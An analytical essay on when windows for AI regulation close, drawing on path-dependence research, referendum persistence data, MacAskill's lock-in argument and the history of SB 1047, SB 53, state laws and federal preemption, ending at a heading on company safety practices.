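Supporters of a ban or a licensing system can grant all four premises and still object that hiring experts preserves a government's ability to write good rules but does nothing to keep a ban enforceable. If Miotti is right that a ban will be enforceable for only a few more years, a government could spend those years preparing and end up with an excellent agency that is too late to enforce one. Some preparation would help even then, such as research into detecting smaller data centres, but a government would have to choose it with enforcement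 in mind.

Winter and Bullock answer that governments have a poor record of predicting where technology will go, that authoritarian states would carry on regardless, and that a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future. They say that people who want more should support the programme anyway and keep campaigning. Bullock repeats in July that, even for them, it would be better than the status quo. That is probably true if the programme adds to other efforts. It is less clear if legislators who have passed a reporting law feel they have dealt with AI, which is one of the ways Kingdon says a policy window can close.

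Deciding when to stop waiting is harder. Another of Bullock's readers praised the essay for separating the building of capacity from the decision to use it, but said the decision is the difficult part. Winter and Bullock would have governments act once it "becomes clear" that regulation is needed, but Collingridge warned that by then control is expensive. Their essay mentions a partial remedy, which is for a legislature to pass rules in advance that take effect only when a stated condition is met. A law might require outside approval for any new model once a government test shows that such models can break into well-defended networks unaided. The legislature would have to agree on the test while the danger was still uncertain, but it would no longer need to find a majority during an emergency.

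## How to test whether an early choice will last

If people can undo a choice a few years after making it, missing the window for it does little harm. Lasting effects make a missed window worse, but they don't automatically favour acting at once, because mistakes last too. In the starting case of the two-date model, the measure has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If its effects last ten times as long, the gain becomes 1,000 and the loss 600, while a year's delay still reduces the gain by 10. A legislature that waits and then finds the window closed loses 693 instead of 63. But acting today is worth 520, so the risk of closure needed to justify it rises from 17.5 to about 25 per cent.

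### What makes a choice stick

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead can decide which of two technologies everyone ends up using. This happens when a technology has increasing returns to adoption, meaning that it becomes more attractive as more people use it. Manufacturers may learn to build it more cheaply, and users may benefit from each other (network effects), as a railway does when its neighbours' trains fit its track.

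*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, describes one of Arthur's examples, in which some people prefer technology A and others prefer B. Each person values their favourite at 10 and the other at 8, and every ten existing users of a technology add 1 to its value. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone chooses A from then on. If a few more people who prefer B had happened to arrive early, B would have won.

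In Arthur's other example, everyone adopts the option that turns out to be worth less. Option A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users, while option B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next user, but B would have been worth 31 if those 90 people had chosen it instead.

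Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this theory, replied that someone would profit by preventing such an outcome. A firm that owns B can sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With Arthur's numbers, the firm would have to subsidise only the first twenty buyers, at a total cost of about 60, and a hundred users would be about 390 better off than with A. Puffert answers that the firm has to know how good B will become, which it usually doesn't when the product is new and the market untested.

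The same example can show how fast a window is closing. If the firm waits until 90 people use A, it has to match the 19 that A offers newcomers and keep paying until B has 50 users, which costs about 380. Waiting has made the switch six times as expensive, but it is still possible.

Sunk investment is a simpler obstacle. An owner who has already paid for a machine will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Puffert considers this the least interesting kind of path dependence, because it ends when the machine wears out. The effect can last much longer if the parts of a system have to fit together. When a railway replaces worn-out wheels, the new ones have to fit the existing track, and when the track wears out, its replacement has to fit those wheels.

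Laws also last because people organise to keep what they gain from them. The political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's reasoning to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). State pensions, which Pierson had studied earlier, are an example. Once workers' contributions pay for today's pensioners, a government that wants people to save for themselves has to make one generation pay twice, for its parents' pensions and for its own. Pensioners can also vote against the change. Pierson thought politics was worse than markets at correcting mistakes, partly because a bad law has no competitors to displace it and partly because lawmakers often deliberately make laws hard to repeal.

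### Keyboards, reactors and railway track

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. As Paul David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. Remington took over production in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were still only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors soon had typewriters that couldn't jam and more sensible key layouts.

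Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Since manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply and typists found it hard to change their habits, the main makers of other designs began to offer QWERTY as well between 1895 and 1905.

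David believed that the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, made up the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis examined the evidence in 1990 and found the experiments dubious. They cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and concluded that the gains could never cover the cost of retraining. If retraining took 100 hours, a typist who typed for two hours each working day and became 4 per cent faster would need about five years to recover that time. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the problems typists and manufacturers had at the time.

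The critics are less convincing on how QWERTY won. Puffert, who helped David with the research for the 1985 paper, points out that they never addressed the typing schools. The critics suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did. QWERTY is probably a real example of an early accident that lasted, but a poor example of a harmful one. A claim that a window is closing is true only if the early choice would both last and do harm, and being stuck with it does no harm if the alternative was no better.

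Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. The US Navy developed this design for submarines, where a compact reactor mattered more than cheap electricity. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, light water was the most developed design, and the plant that opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 used it. Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete, even though many experts considered it inferior.

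Liebowitz and Margolis expected sponsors to back a better technology that had fallen behind, but in nuclear power sponsors backed the design that was already ahead. American manufacturers sold early light-water plants at a loss to win customers, and the US government helped to promote the design in Europe. It is hard to tell whether the experts were right that light water was inferior, because no other design has had as much money or operating experience. Determined governments could still choose other designs. Canada built heavy-water reactors and Britain built gas-cooled ones, although France gave up on its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and switched to light water.

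The railways of the American South looked at least as hard to change. In the 1880s they had more than 11,000 miles of track with the rails five feet apart, while most of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches, so freight cars could not run directly from one network to the other. Over about two days, starting on 31 May 1886, crews across the South moved one rail three inches inwards, leaving a gap of 4 feet 9 inches, which was close enough for northern trains.

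The companies had prepared for months. They agreed on the date and the new width at a meeting in Atlanta that February, and crews set many of the new spikes in advance. Many of the companies also belonged to a cartel that fixed freight rates, so they were used to acting together.

The southern railways were also joining the larger network, so increasing returns favoured the change. Persuading the rest of the country to adopt five feet would have been harder. Puffert notes that engineers have usually preferred a gauge wider than 4 feet 8½ inches, which George Stephenson carried over from the coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use Stephenson's gauge. A minority's quick switch to the majority's standard is therefore weak evidence that the majority could switch.

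### How long laws last

Writers choose cases like these because they are striking, so the cases don't show how often political choices last. *How long do policy changes matter* (2023) offers evidence on how often they do, from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff's study of more than 800 policies on which US states have held close referendums since 1900.

Freitas-Groff compared only proposals whose vote fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Comparing all the proposals that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to survive. Something as minor as the weather might have changed the result of such a close vote, so the proposals that narrowly passed should otherwise be much like those that narrowly failed. If more of the ones that passed are in force decades later, the vote itself is the likely reason.

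After a hundred years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. The gap had therefore shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 40. Roughly two-thirds of the shrinkage came from failed proposals that passed later, and the rest from laws that were no longer in force. Most of the later passages happened within the first few years or decades, which may be too late for someone who needs a law before 2030.

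Charities that evaluate political campaigns often assume a win brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks a win probably gives a policy at least a hundred extra years in force on average. The figures were similar across policy topics and for policies with large and small effects on state budgets.

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum tends to happen when interest in its subject is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and nobody reopens the question. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that laws build up their own support over time. This fits poorly with Pierson's argument, although a pension has millions of recipients to defend it and many referendum measures have no comparable group. If a law survives because nobody is paying attention to it, a campaigner for repeal who gets it back into the news has a fair chance,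 but if organised beneficiaries are defending it, publicity will rouse them too.

AI keeps attracting attention, and Freitas-Groff found somewhat less persistence for policies that were likely to attract more interest after the vote, affected more people directly, or had more news coverage beforehand. In a simulation, winning had about a quarter less effect after a century if support was above 55 per cent, since popular proposals tend to pass eventually anyway. Failed bills in Congress often return in a weaker form. So the headline figure is probably too high for a popular and much-discussed AI law, but nobody has measured by how much.

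A law can also become irrelevant while it is still in force. Freitas-Groff suspects that technological change may make a policy useless before political change ends it. For example, a law with a cost threshold like SB 1047's could still be in force in a century but no longer apply to anything.

### Effects that seem to last for centuries

Economists have reported effects that last far longer than a referendum's. For example, they have linked the slave trade to slower development in Africa today, and medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis. These studies typically compare many places and find that places that differed in the distant past still differ long afterwards.

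Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that the usual statistics make links between a place's past and its present look far more certain than they are. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so 250 towns may contain much less independent information than 250 unrelated observations would. In simulations, Conley and Kelly scattered 250 imaginary towns on a map and gave each two random values, one for the past and one for the present. Each set of values varied smoothly across the map, but the two sets were unrelated. A standard test should have found a link in about 5 per cent of the simulations, but it found one in 38 per cent, and in 8 per cent the link looked overwhelming.

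Conley and Kelly then rechecked one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Most of the original results had p-values of about 0.001 or lower, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a link. After they corrected for regional trends and the resemblance between neighbours, only two results were significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more at 10 per cent. Müller and Watson (2024), in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, also found that such data can produce false links even after the common corrections.

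This doesn't prove that the distant past has no influence, and Conley and Kelly write that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Their criticism hardly affects Freitas-Groff, who compared narrow winners with narrow losers instead of one region with another. So there is good evidence that some political choices last a century, and weak evidence in either direction about much longer periods.

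### Whether AI could make choices permanent

History may be a poor guide to how long a choice will last if AI removes the forces that have undone past choices. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. Rulers have always died, later generations have disagreed with earlier ones, and institutions have drifted from their founders' aims. MacAskill thinks all of this could change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

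Suppose one state dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and put that AGI in charge of its AI army and police. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the systems learned and changed, officials could reload the original AGI to check that their goals were still the same. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

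People might also hold on to power by living indefinitely or copying their minds. They might design the next generation to share their values, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. There could be fewer shocks too, because a civilisation that had already invented nearly everything would face no disruptive inventions, and a world government would have no foreign rivals. Even without a world government, the first settlers of a star system could keep it for good if defending it was much easier than attacking it.

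MacAskill doesn't claim to be sure of any of this. In the essay, he estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, and that most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

MacAskill's concept of "lock-in escape velocity" matters most for closing-window claims. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to start such a process.

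Whether a government reaches escape velocity depends on how quickly its risk of failure falls. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each stage, it has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the first seven, which take 1,270 years. It will almost certainly fall eventually, but because the stages keep getting longer, it has about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk of failure starts at 10 per cent and halves at each stage, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. These numbers are invented, and MacAskill gives no such figures. To show that a real government was near escape velocity, someone would need evidence that each period in power was making the next one safer, even as the periods got longer.

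Some readers object that the same technologies would make society less stable. They argue that minds able to redesign themselves would become very different from one another, and those that kept their values fixed would lose to those that continued to adapt. Immortal rulers would have to keep up with new technology to stay in power. Settlements around different stars would develop differently because messages between them would take years.

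MacAskill's essay contains a partial answer: rigidity is a handicap only if there are competitors. Under a world government, or behind defences nobody could break, a society could stay the same without losing to rivals. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether competition would continue. A permanent constitution would also require an AGI that reliably pursued the goals its makers intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

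In *The scope of longtermism*, David Thorstad argues that our actions shape the distant future less often than people think, partly because most effects fade. American bombers devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

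The bombing cases are less relevant to MacAskill's argument than they seem, because people wanted to repair the damage, whereas in MacAskill's scenarios somebody powerful is working to make the effect last.

Thorstad's other reason is harder to answer. Even if an effect lasts, people may not be able to tell in advance whether it will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms largely cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and nobody can say even now whether it was for the better. Thorstad gives a formula for how much a forecast should count when nobody has a prior reason to expect good or harm:

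weight on the forecast = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the forecast's errors ÷ variance of the true values)

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the forecast gets a weight of one half. If the errors' standard deviation is three times that of the true values, their variance is nine times as large and the weight is a tenth.

Thorstad applies this doubt to AI. People in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. Many later decided that the company was not a strong advocate for safety, and in 2023 their allies lost their seats on its board. Thorstad suggests that the money may have helped build the dangerous systems they feared. Tracking asteroids is one of Thorstad's exceptions to this doubt, because extinction would certainly last and astronomers can predict orbits.

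*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* accepts that some effects may last but finds no evidence that anyone can predict their value. For example, a space treaty signed today might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could help write later. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that nobody can justifiably expect any current action to do noticeable good over the next billion years or more.

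Most claims that an AI window is closing don't depend on such distant effects. Someone who wants a law to be working in 2060 can rely on Freitas-Groff's referendum evidence without showing that the law's effects will last a billion years. But anyone who multiplies the importance of a decision by all the future people it might affect has to answer Thorstad's objection.

### Questions to ask about any case

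One test is whether the people who would pay for a switch would also benefit from it. If they wouldn't, the switch can fail even when its total benefits exceed its costs. The southern railways moved their own rails and gained easier connections with the North. But David noted that employers had little reason to pay to retrain typists, who could take the new skill to another firm.

One test is who could block a reversal. Repealing a US federal law usually requires a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so a minority can keep an unpopular law in place. A company, by contrast, can drop one of its own policies in an afternoon if no contract or law prevents it.

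One test of whether an early choice will last is who gains from it and how well organised they are, which can change quickly. A new agency may have few supporters in its first year, but after ten years it has staff and suppliers who depend on it. Companies that fought a rule may defend it once they have paid to comply, because repeal would help competitors that haven't. The chance of fixing a bad law later therefore depends partly on how soon its defenders organise.

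One test is whether anyone has reversed a similar arrangement. In 1955, 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected a change to driving on the right. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and the whole country changed sides on a Sunday morning in September 1967. If there are no examples of reversal, the next question is whether anybody tried. Only about one in five of the measures that narrowly passed in Freitas-Groff's study were gone after a century, but if people had stopped thinking about them, many of the survivors may never have faced a serious attempt at repeal. A constitution enforced by AGI has no precedent, so a forecast of how long it would last has to rest on who would want to change it, who would have the means to do so and who could stop them.

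## Legislation: do missed chances come back?

A bill that fails one year can return the next, but its sponsors may still have lost something, depending on how much weaker the second version is and what happens while there is no law. American legislators have now had two years to try again after their first big defeats over AI, long enough to check a December 2024 argument about whether those early attempts were wise.

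### Leicht's case against pushing early

Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that AI safety advocates had tried to get too much out of the policy window that ChatGPT opened in late 2022. California's SB 1047 had failed and left an organised opposition behind. President Biden's executive order on AI safety looked unlikely to survive the change of president. The EU had passed its AI Act, but doing so had used up a lot of political goodwill.

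Laws against future dangers are hard to sell, because companies face the paperwork at once and nobody's life gets visibly better for years. Fights over such laws also create lasting opponents. Open-source academics and smaller companies went on opposing SB 1047 even after its supporters made large concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster next time. Allies can be a problem too. When the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill, critics could portray it as an attempt by interested parties to slow AI down. (Leicht's further worry, that early warnings would cost advocates their credibility, is a separate matter.)

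Leicht would rather have used the window to build up government bodies such as the AI Safety Institutes in Britain and the United States. These bodies met little resistance, and officials would trust their advice when the next window opened.

Leicht makes an exception for people who believed this was the only chance, arguing that they should have pushed harder because the laws they got were too weak to deal with the risks they feared. Leicht also concedes that the argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, with no smaller accidents to give warning. So the advice to hold back depends on a forecast that the window will reopen in time.

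### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have required annual independent audits from January 2026. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, and to have safeguards in place before they began training it.

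Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and promised to work with the legislature on another approach.

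Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. Large developers now have to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers of any size have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law has no shutdown requirement, no duties that apply before training and no compulsory audits.

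New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own:

| | SB 1047, vetoed Sept 2024 | SB 53, signed Sept 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Illinois law, signed July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Annual independent audit | From January 2026 | No | Yes | No | From January 2028 |
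| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million each | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. Compulsory audits start two years later than they would have under SB 1047, and in a different state. None of the three laws includes SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

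The Illinois audits are also less ambitious than those in SB 1047. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the Illinois audits as a check that companies are following their own safety standards. An auditor could therefore approve a company that had followed all its own standards but released a dangerous model.

However, in the fifteen months between the veto and the day SB 53 took effect, no frontier model is known to have caused the kind of disaster SB 1047 addressed. California might have been lucky, and SB 1047 might not have prevented a disaster anyway. But the measurable harm from the delay so far is a weaker law.

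In the two-date model, waiting is worthwhile when the legislature learns something from it. After the veto, California convened a group of experts, whose report emphasised whistleblower protection. The group also favoured third-party assessments. Legislators amended SB 53 to require them, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law left them out. SB 53 also still selects models by size, the main feature Newsom had objected to. It covers those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year.

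Newsom's call for adaptability had some effect, since a state department can now recommend new definitions, though the legislature has to adopt them. On audits, the year of study supported a stricter law, but the legislature passed a looser one. Bargaining seems to explain the difference better than evidence does.

### How California's text spread

New York's RAISE Act shows how a weak first law, in this case California's SB 53, can become a precedent. New York's legislators had passed a bill much closer to SB 1047 before California settled on SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's.

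The two sides compromised in December 2025. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislative leaders strengthened what the governor had offered. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that the amended act still lost its audits, its ban on risky releases and its protections for whistleblowers. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline and gained an office with broad power to write further rules, which California's law doesn't provide.

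If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Hochul would have had a stricter law to copy. But she might have found another reason to weaken New York's bill, so we can't blame the result entirely on California's delay. Illinois also didn't follow the precedent. It adopted audits three months after New York dropped them, despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

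### How Leicht's forecast has done

Leicht was right that 2024 wasn't the last chance for a state law and that the opposition would return. Trump revoked Biden's order within seven weeks of the essay. The American AI Safety Institute survived the change of president, as Leicht had hoped such bodies would, although the new administration removed "safety" from its name.

The early push seems to have done less harm than Leicht feared, and some good. The veto of SB 1047 led to the expert group, and the bill was the model for both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If advocates had not pushed for SB 1047 in 2024, Wiener would have had less to bring back in 2025. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the sequence is hard to reconcile with the idea that a failed bill only uses up goodwill.

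Leicht doubted that the early campaigns had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely. Whether that doubt was right is still open, because the state laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could also argue that the chance has not come back, since the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Whether a window has reopened therefore depends on both the deadline and what the law contains.

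### Preemption: the same proposal on worse terms

Opponents of state AI laws have had several chances of their own. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on such laws as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating new language by 19 November.

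This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The attempt failed within two weeks. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that Republicans were "still looking at other places". His remark is evidence that he didn't see the bill as the last chance, whatever the campaign around it implied.

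Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the executive order Trump signed on 11 December, which directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't override state law by order, so the state laws stayed in force, and in March 2026 the White House was again urging Congress to act.

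On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the next version, a 269-page draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and only for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could be liable for up to $1 million a day for violations.

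Within a year, the proposal to restrict state AI laws had gone from lasting ten years to lasting three, and it now covered only laws about AI development rather than AI laws in general. It had also gained fairly demanding federal safety rules, having started with none. Even so, Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" because it would stop the states from going further than Congress.

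This fits O'Bagy's argument that preemption gets harder as states legislate. By July 2026 three states had frontier laws to defend. But the need for Democratic votes and growing worry about AI would also have made preemption harder, and nobody has separated the effects. Whatever the cause, preemption became harder over time, but supporters were wrong to treat each bill as the last chance.

Supporters kept using the same argument for urgency. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) complains that at every stage the administration equated guardrails with surrendering America's lead to China. Trahan answers that California's law has been in force since January and many of the leading AI companies are still there. So one fairly light law didn't drive them out within a year, which is some evidence against the strongest warnings but little evidence of what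 fifty stricter laws would do.

### What brought federal legislation back

Federal safety rules seemed out of reach in 2025. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 changed the debate in Washington, and in early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

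In September, the AI industry issued new warnings about the national security risks of its own models. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, thought companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day. Two days later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

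The incidents of 2026 brought the subject back but did not produce a law. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem and proposals were ready, but the politics had not changed. The politics changed on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

People disagree about how much AI had to do with that. Trahan cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor, and local votes on data centres in ten states, nearly all of which favoured limits. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside certain local contests. If Hashim is right, the best opening yet for a federal AI law came largely from discontent about other things. Campaigners couldn't have arranged that discontent, but they could have known since 2024 that an election was coming and prepared a bill for it.

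Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027. It would require testing and approval for the most powerful models, and its preemption would be narrower. Democrats may have 56 senators, so they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven, plus about thirty Republicans in the House. Londono therefore thinks the same Congress offers an opening for light regulation. Hashim thinks Trump might sign something stricter, because he hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition.

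Some of what California gave up in 2025 is being proposed again. Trahan is updating the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and to let the government pause models when a developer fails to deal with catastrophic risk. Another bill, by a Democrat and a Republican, would require a "kill switch", one of the features that made SB 1047 so controversial. These are still proposals, so a campaigner can't yet claim to have regained what was lost in the veto.

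### Section 230

Some early choices have been much harder to revisit. In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post by not treating them as the publisher of that content. Google and Facebook didn't exist yet, but the companies that grew under the rule became its best-organised defenders.

Presidents of both parties have criticised Section 230. Joe Biden called for its repeal while running for president, and in December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it left Section 230 alone. Congress overrode the veto. Congress made its main exception to the law in 2018, concerning sex trafficking. Many Democrats thought platforms removed too little and many Republicans thought they removed too much, so even when a majority wanted change, they often couldn't agree on a particular one.

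Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws. States couldn't try, the way Illinois tried audits, to make platforms liable for users' posts, so Congress had no local experiments to learn from. Supporters of the rule see this as a strength, because they credit it with making an open internet possible. But people who wanted a different rule missed their chance in 1996 and have waited thirty years for another.

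As Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports, the journalist Casey Newton points out that years of debate about social media after 2016 led to no meaningful rules from Congress. Newton fears that Congress will repeat this history with AI. Judges and juries did most of the regulating of social media instead, so critics of the platforms did get another chance, but it came slowly.

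### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, after researchers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the compound. New York City banned the fuel, and the manufacturer suspended sales while the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

That spring Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, in effect claimed that a window was closing. He warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that, by the time the public and the government noticed, nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol and many cars would run on nothing else. He gave no date, but the mechanism he described worked much as he predicted.

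A committee of experts reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, and sales resumed that year. The committee had studied drivers and garage workers for only a few months, and it asked the government to continue the research. The government didn't, and industry paid for most of the work on lead in petrol over the next four decades. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996.

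The chance came back when General Motors, which had helped to create leaded petrol and had profited from it, began to need petrol without lead. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict limits on exhaust fumes, which carmakers could meet only with catalytic converters, and lead ruins converters. By then the delay had done enormous damage. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of about 2.6 points each, or 824 million points in total.

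### The EU's postponement

In one European Union case, the length of the delay is known exactly. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply weren't ready.

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as toys were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, had already begun in August 2025.

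This delay is milder than a veto, because the duties stay in the law and will begin unless lawmakers change it again. Its stated purpose was to have the standards ready for companies and regulators before the duties begin. But the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Because of the 16-month delay, it is now exempt for as long as its design stays much the same, which could be permanently.

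### Which chances recur

These cases differ in what happens if nobody acts, who benefits from that, and whether anyone else is free to try.

| Case | If nobody acts | Organised beneficiaries | Others free to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California after the 2024 veto | No safety law | AI developers | Yes | Weaker law after a year |
| Preemption after the 2025 vote | States keep legislating | States and safety groups | Yes | Several new attempts, on worse terms |
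| Section 230 | Platforms stay protected | Platforms | Not the states | One main exception in 30 years |
| Leaded petrol after 1926 | Sales continue | Fuel and car companies | Yes | Phase-out after nearly 50 years |
| EU postponement | Duties begin on the new date | Companies that launch before then | Yes, within limits | 12 to 16 months, longer for exempt products |

A durable default favours people who like things as they are, because their opponents have to assemble the majority. That advantage alone can't make a chance disappear, since AI developers had it in California and still faced a new law within a year. Leaded petrol also became harder to abandon each year, as Americans bought more cars that needed it. A campaigner who claims that an AI law will soon be impossible should therefore be able to point to something growing in the same way, such as the number of firms whose business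 depends on there being no law.

A ban on later action is more serious because it removes the other places where a chance might come back. After Newsom's veto, New York and Illinois could still legislate. Had the ten-year moratorium become law and survived in court, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their current rules until 2035, unless Congress lifted it sooner. When preemption failed, its supporters could try again in four months, but if it had passed, its opponents might have had to wait ten years. Of all the closing-window claims in this dispute, the states' claim in June 2025 was the best founded.

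A three-year limit would reduce that danger because states would regain their powers unless Congress voted to extend the ban. But Congress often extends temporary measures. In 1998 it barred states for three years from taxing internet access, then renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

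## Company safety practices: which can be adopted later and which cannot

A company can change its own rules without 60 votes in the Senate, so starting late is generally less of a problem for its operating practices, such as who monitors a model during training and who can stop it, than for legislation. This advantage is less certain for training methods, which affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning, and mostly absent for ownership structures, which determine who makes the company's final decisions.

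### OpenAI's late reforms

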